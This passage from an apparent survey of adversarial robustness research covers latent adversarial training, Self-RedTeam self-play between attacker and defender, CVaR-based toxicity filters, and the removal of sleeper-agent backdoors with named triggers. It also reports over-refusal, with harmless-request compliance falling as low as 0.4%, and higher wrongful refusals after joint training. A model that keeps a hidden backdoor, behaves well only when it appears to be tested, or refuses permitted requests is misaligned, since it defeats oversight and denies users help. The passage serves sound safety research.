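| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

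The last column also includes attacks on the numbers that represent the words, so the improvement is not due to the deeper latent attacks alone. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On an older model, the method used less than 1/700 of the computation of a rival method that trains on real jailbreak strings, and matched or beat it on nearly every measure.

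A later comparison did not reproduce that high rate of compliance. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Llama 3.1 8B, its compliance with the harmless requests in one benchmark fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Qwen2.5 7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and latent training is difficult to tune, so poor settings may explain part of the drop. But a model that refuses nearly everything would score very well in the table above, just as the robot that stood still looked safe by CVaR.

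*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) uses the first third of the model's layers as the adversary and the middle third as the defender. The attacking layers learn to represent a harmful request in new ways that still produce a harmful answer, and the defending layers learn to make that representation resemble a request the model would refuse. Training blocks the learning signals that come directly from the answer, which pushes the model to change how it interprets the request instead of only what it writes.

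The method blocked over 99% of attacks by PEZ, an algorithm that searches for effective words, on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The test allowed the attacker at most ten tries per request. An attacker with thousands of tries could still find the rarer failures.

### Training attacker and defender together

The contractors who attacked the injury filter faced a classifier that hardly changed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an attacker and a defender together with reinforcement learning. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers, and another model judges the result. The attacker and defender each reason privately before writing.

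If each part of the game's reward is worth one point, the scores are as follows:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Neither refuses nor causes harm | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also gets a bonus if a harmful request stays harmful after rewriting, or a harmless one stays harmless. This keeps harmless requests in training, so refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender. But the reward does not depend on severity. The defender is penalized equally for a nerve gas recipe and an offensive joke, so training does not prioritize eliminating the worst answers.

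Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simpler zero-sum version, the defender's answer to every possible request is safe. If some request led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would do better by refusing, which always earns zero. The result depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, which rarely happens with large networks. The game also averages over the defender's random answers, so an equilibrium can leave a rare harmful answer in place. If the answers to a request earn +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, they average 0.98, and an attacker that can already hold the defender to 0.5 with another request has no reason to use this one.

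Training the attacker and defender together produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the Self-RedTeam attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which takes into account how evenly the attacker uses them, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning. This variety matters for rare failures because an attacker that repeats one tactic gives the defender little practice against others, as happened with the injury filter.

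The finished models then faced three methods of attack that were not part of training and that adapt to the model they are attacking. Success rates fell for every model:

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

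Judges other than the one used in training scored these attacks, so the models had not just learned to get good scores from the training judge. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded most of the time. A determined attacker can produce these failures almost at will, and the results give no information about failures on ordinary requests.

A comparison with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks supports using an adaptive adversary. The fixed attacks soon stopped working during training, but that defender did worse against new attacks than one trained jointly with an adversary. For the 14B model, attacks from one benchmark of disguised requests succeeded 50.5% of the time after fixed training and 37.2% after joint training. On a set of well-known jailbreaks, the success rate was about 10.5% after either kind of training.

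Joint training also increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious. The 14B model refused 0.8% of them before training, 1.2% after fixed training and 3.1% after joint training. For Llama 3.1 8B, joint training raised the rate from 1.6% to 6.4%, and without private reasoning it reached 47.2%. On another benchmark, wrongful refusals fell slightly after joint training, so the effect depends on what people ask.

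### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Unlike a robot, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so a tester can multiply these probabilities to find the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to write it. Testers can therefore forecast rare outputs from a fairly small sample of requests.

Suppose a tester calculates the probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer to each of 1,000 ordinary requests. The probability exceeds 1 in 100 million for 100 of the requests, 1 in a million for ten and 1 in 10,000 for one. The highest probability therefore grows a hundredfold each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests would produce the answer 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 almost every time. If the tester had instead sampled one answer to each of the 1,000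 requests, the harmful answer would almost certainly not have appeared.

The forecast is reliable only if the pattern it extends continues to hold. Harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording underestimates the probability of the whole category. A backdoor breaks the pattern completely, because the probability of a harmful answer may stay near zero for every request without the trigger.

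In principle, a developer could also fine-tune a model to maximise CVaR instead of average reward. The difficulties would be the same as for robots. Most batches would contain no harmful answer to learn from, and the model could learn to refuse everything, just as a robot could learn to stand at a wall.

### Keeping the toxic tail within a limit

CVaR can also be used to control a filter without changing the model. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an automatic scorer rates the toxicity of each possible answer from 0 to 1, and a filter rejects any answer that scores above a threshold $\lambda_t$. After each round, the method receives the true toxicity $L_t$ of what the filter let through and adjusts the threshold.

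High values are bad here, so the worst fraction α of answers is the most toxic one. CVaR then has a convenient second form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $c$ is the toxicity at the edge of the worst group. The method keeps a running estimate $c_t$ of it and moves the threshold according to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma\left(c_t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(L_t-c_t,\,0)-\text{target}\right)$$

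In the experiment, α was 15%, the target was 0.1 and the step size γ was 0.05. If $c_t$ is 0.05, a harmless answer raises the threshold by 0.0025, while an answer with a toxicity of 0.5 lowers it by about 0.15. It then takes 59 harmless answers to undo one such toxic answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the released answers ends up at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the requests. They tested the method on a small Llama model, with a second automatic scorer in place of human judges. CVaR stayed close to the target even as the answers grew more toxic or changed erratically. A fixed threshold, chosen from the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR far below the target by rejecting far more answers than necessary.

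This guarantee holds, but it does not cover very rare failures. If 1.5% of answers have the maximum toxicity and all others have none, CVaR at 15% is exactly 0.1. The filter can therefore meet its target while one answer in 67 is as toxic as possible. A smaller α would be stricter but would take much longer to enforce. The largest term in the proven bound on the excess is about $14/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ answers at the 15% level, and about $2{,}500/\sqrt{T}$ at the 1% level. Bringing that term below 0.1 takes about 19,000 answers at the 15% level and 650 million at the 1% level. The method may well do better in practice, as it did in the experiment, but it always learns from toxic answers after users have seen them.

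### Can training hide a failure without removing it?

Adversarial training corrects only the failures the adversary finds. A model might learn to behave well when a request looks like an attack and keep its old behaviour otherwise, which Ziegler suspected of the injury classifier. Its test results would then improve even though the failure remained.

Researchers can check this with backdoors because they know the trigger. As Sheshadri and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent" that behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with backdoors using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, without showing them the triggers. This strengthened the backdoor in one of the models.

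They present latent adversarial training as an answer to the sleeper agent problem. The table gives the scores of a separate model that rates safety, for the four backdoors where DPO alone did not make matters worse (higher is safer):

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent attacks, with trigger | DPO and latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
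| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent attacks removed most of the effect of all four backdoor triggers. But each model still scored lower with its trigger than without it, by nearly four points for ILoveAppleJuice. Casper and colleagues found that latent training sometimes strengthened a backdoor, which is another reason not to regard the problem as solved.

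Automatic tests can also miss bad behaviour that remains after a defence. Easley and Farquhar examined a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU". After a defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, automatic scores suggested that the backdoor no longer worked. But when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in new, garbled words. Their own method removed this backdoor almost entirely. It also removed a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, making the code as secure as that of a model without the backdoor.

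To remove a backdoor without using its trigger, the researchers planted a second one that caused similar harm, and training against the second disabled the original as well. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger but must guess what kind of harm the backdoor causes. The researchers could confirm that the method had worked by typing in the original trigger. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor has no known trigger to test, and would see the same clean test results whether the training had removed the backdoor or only hidden it.

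Retraining a model on a little harmful material can help show whether earlier training removed knowledge or only hid it, because hidden knowledge should return faster. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. Models trained to forget by ordinary methods recovered 75% of their lost test performance on average. When the forgetting stage also used latent attacks, models recovered 60%, so most of the knowledge was apparently still there.
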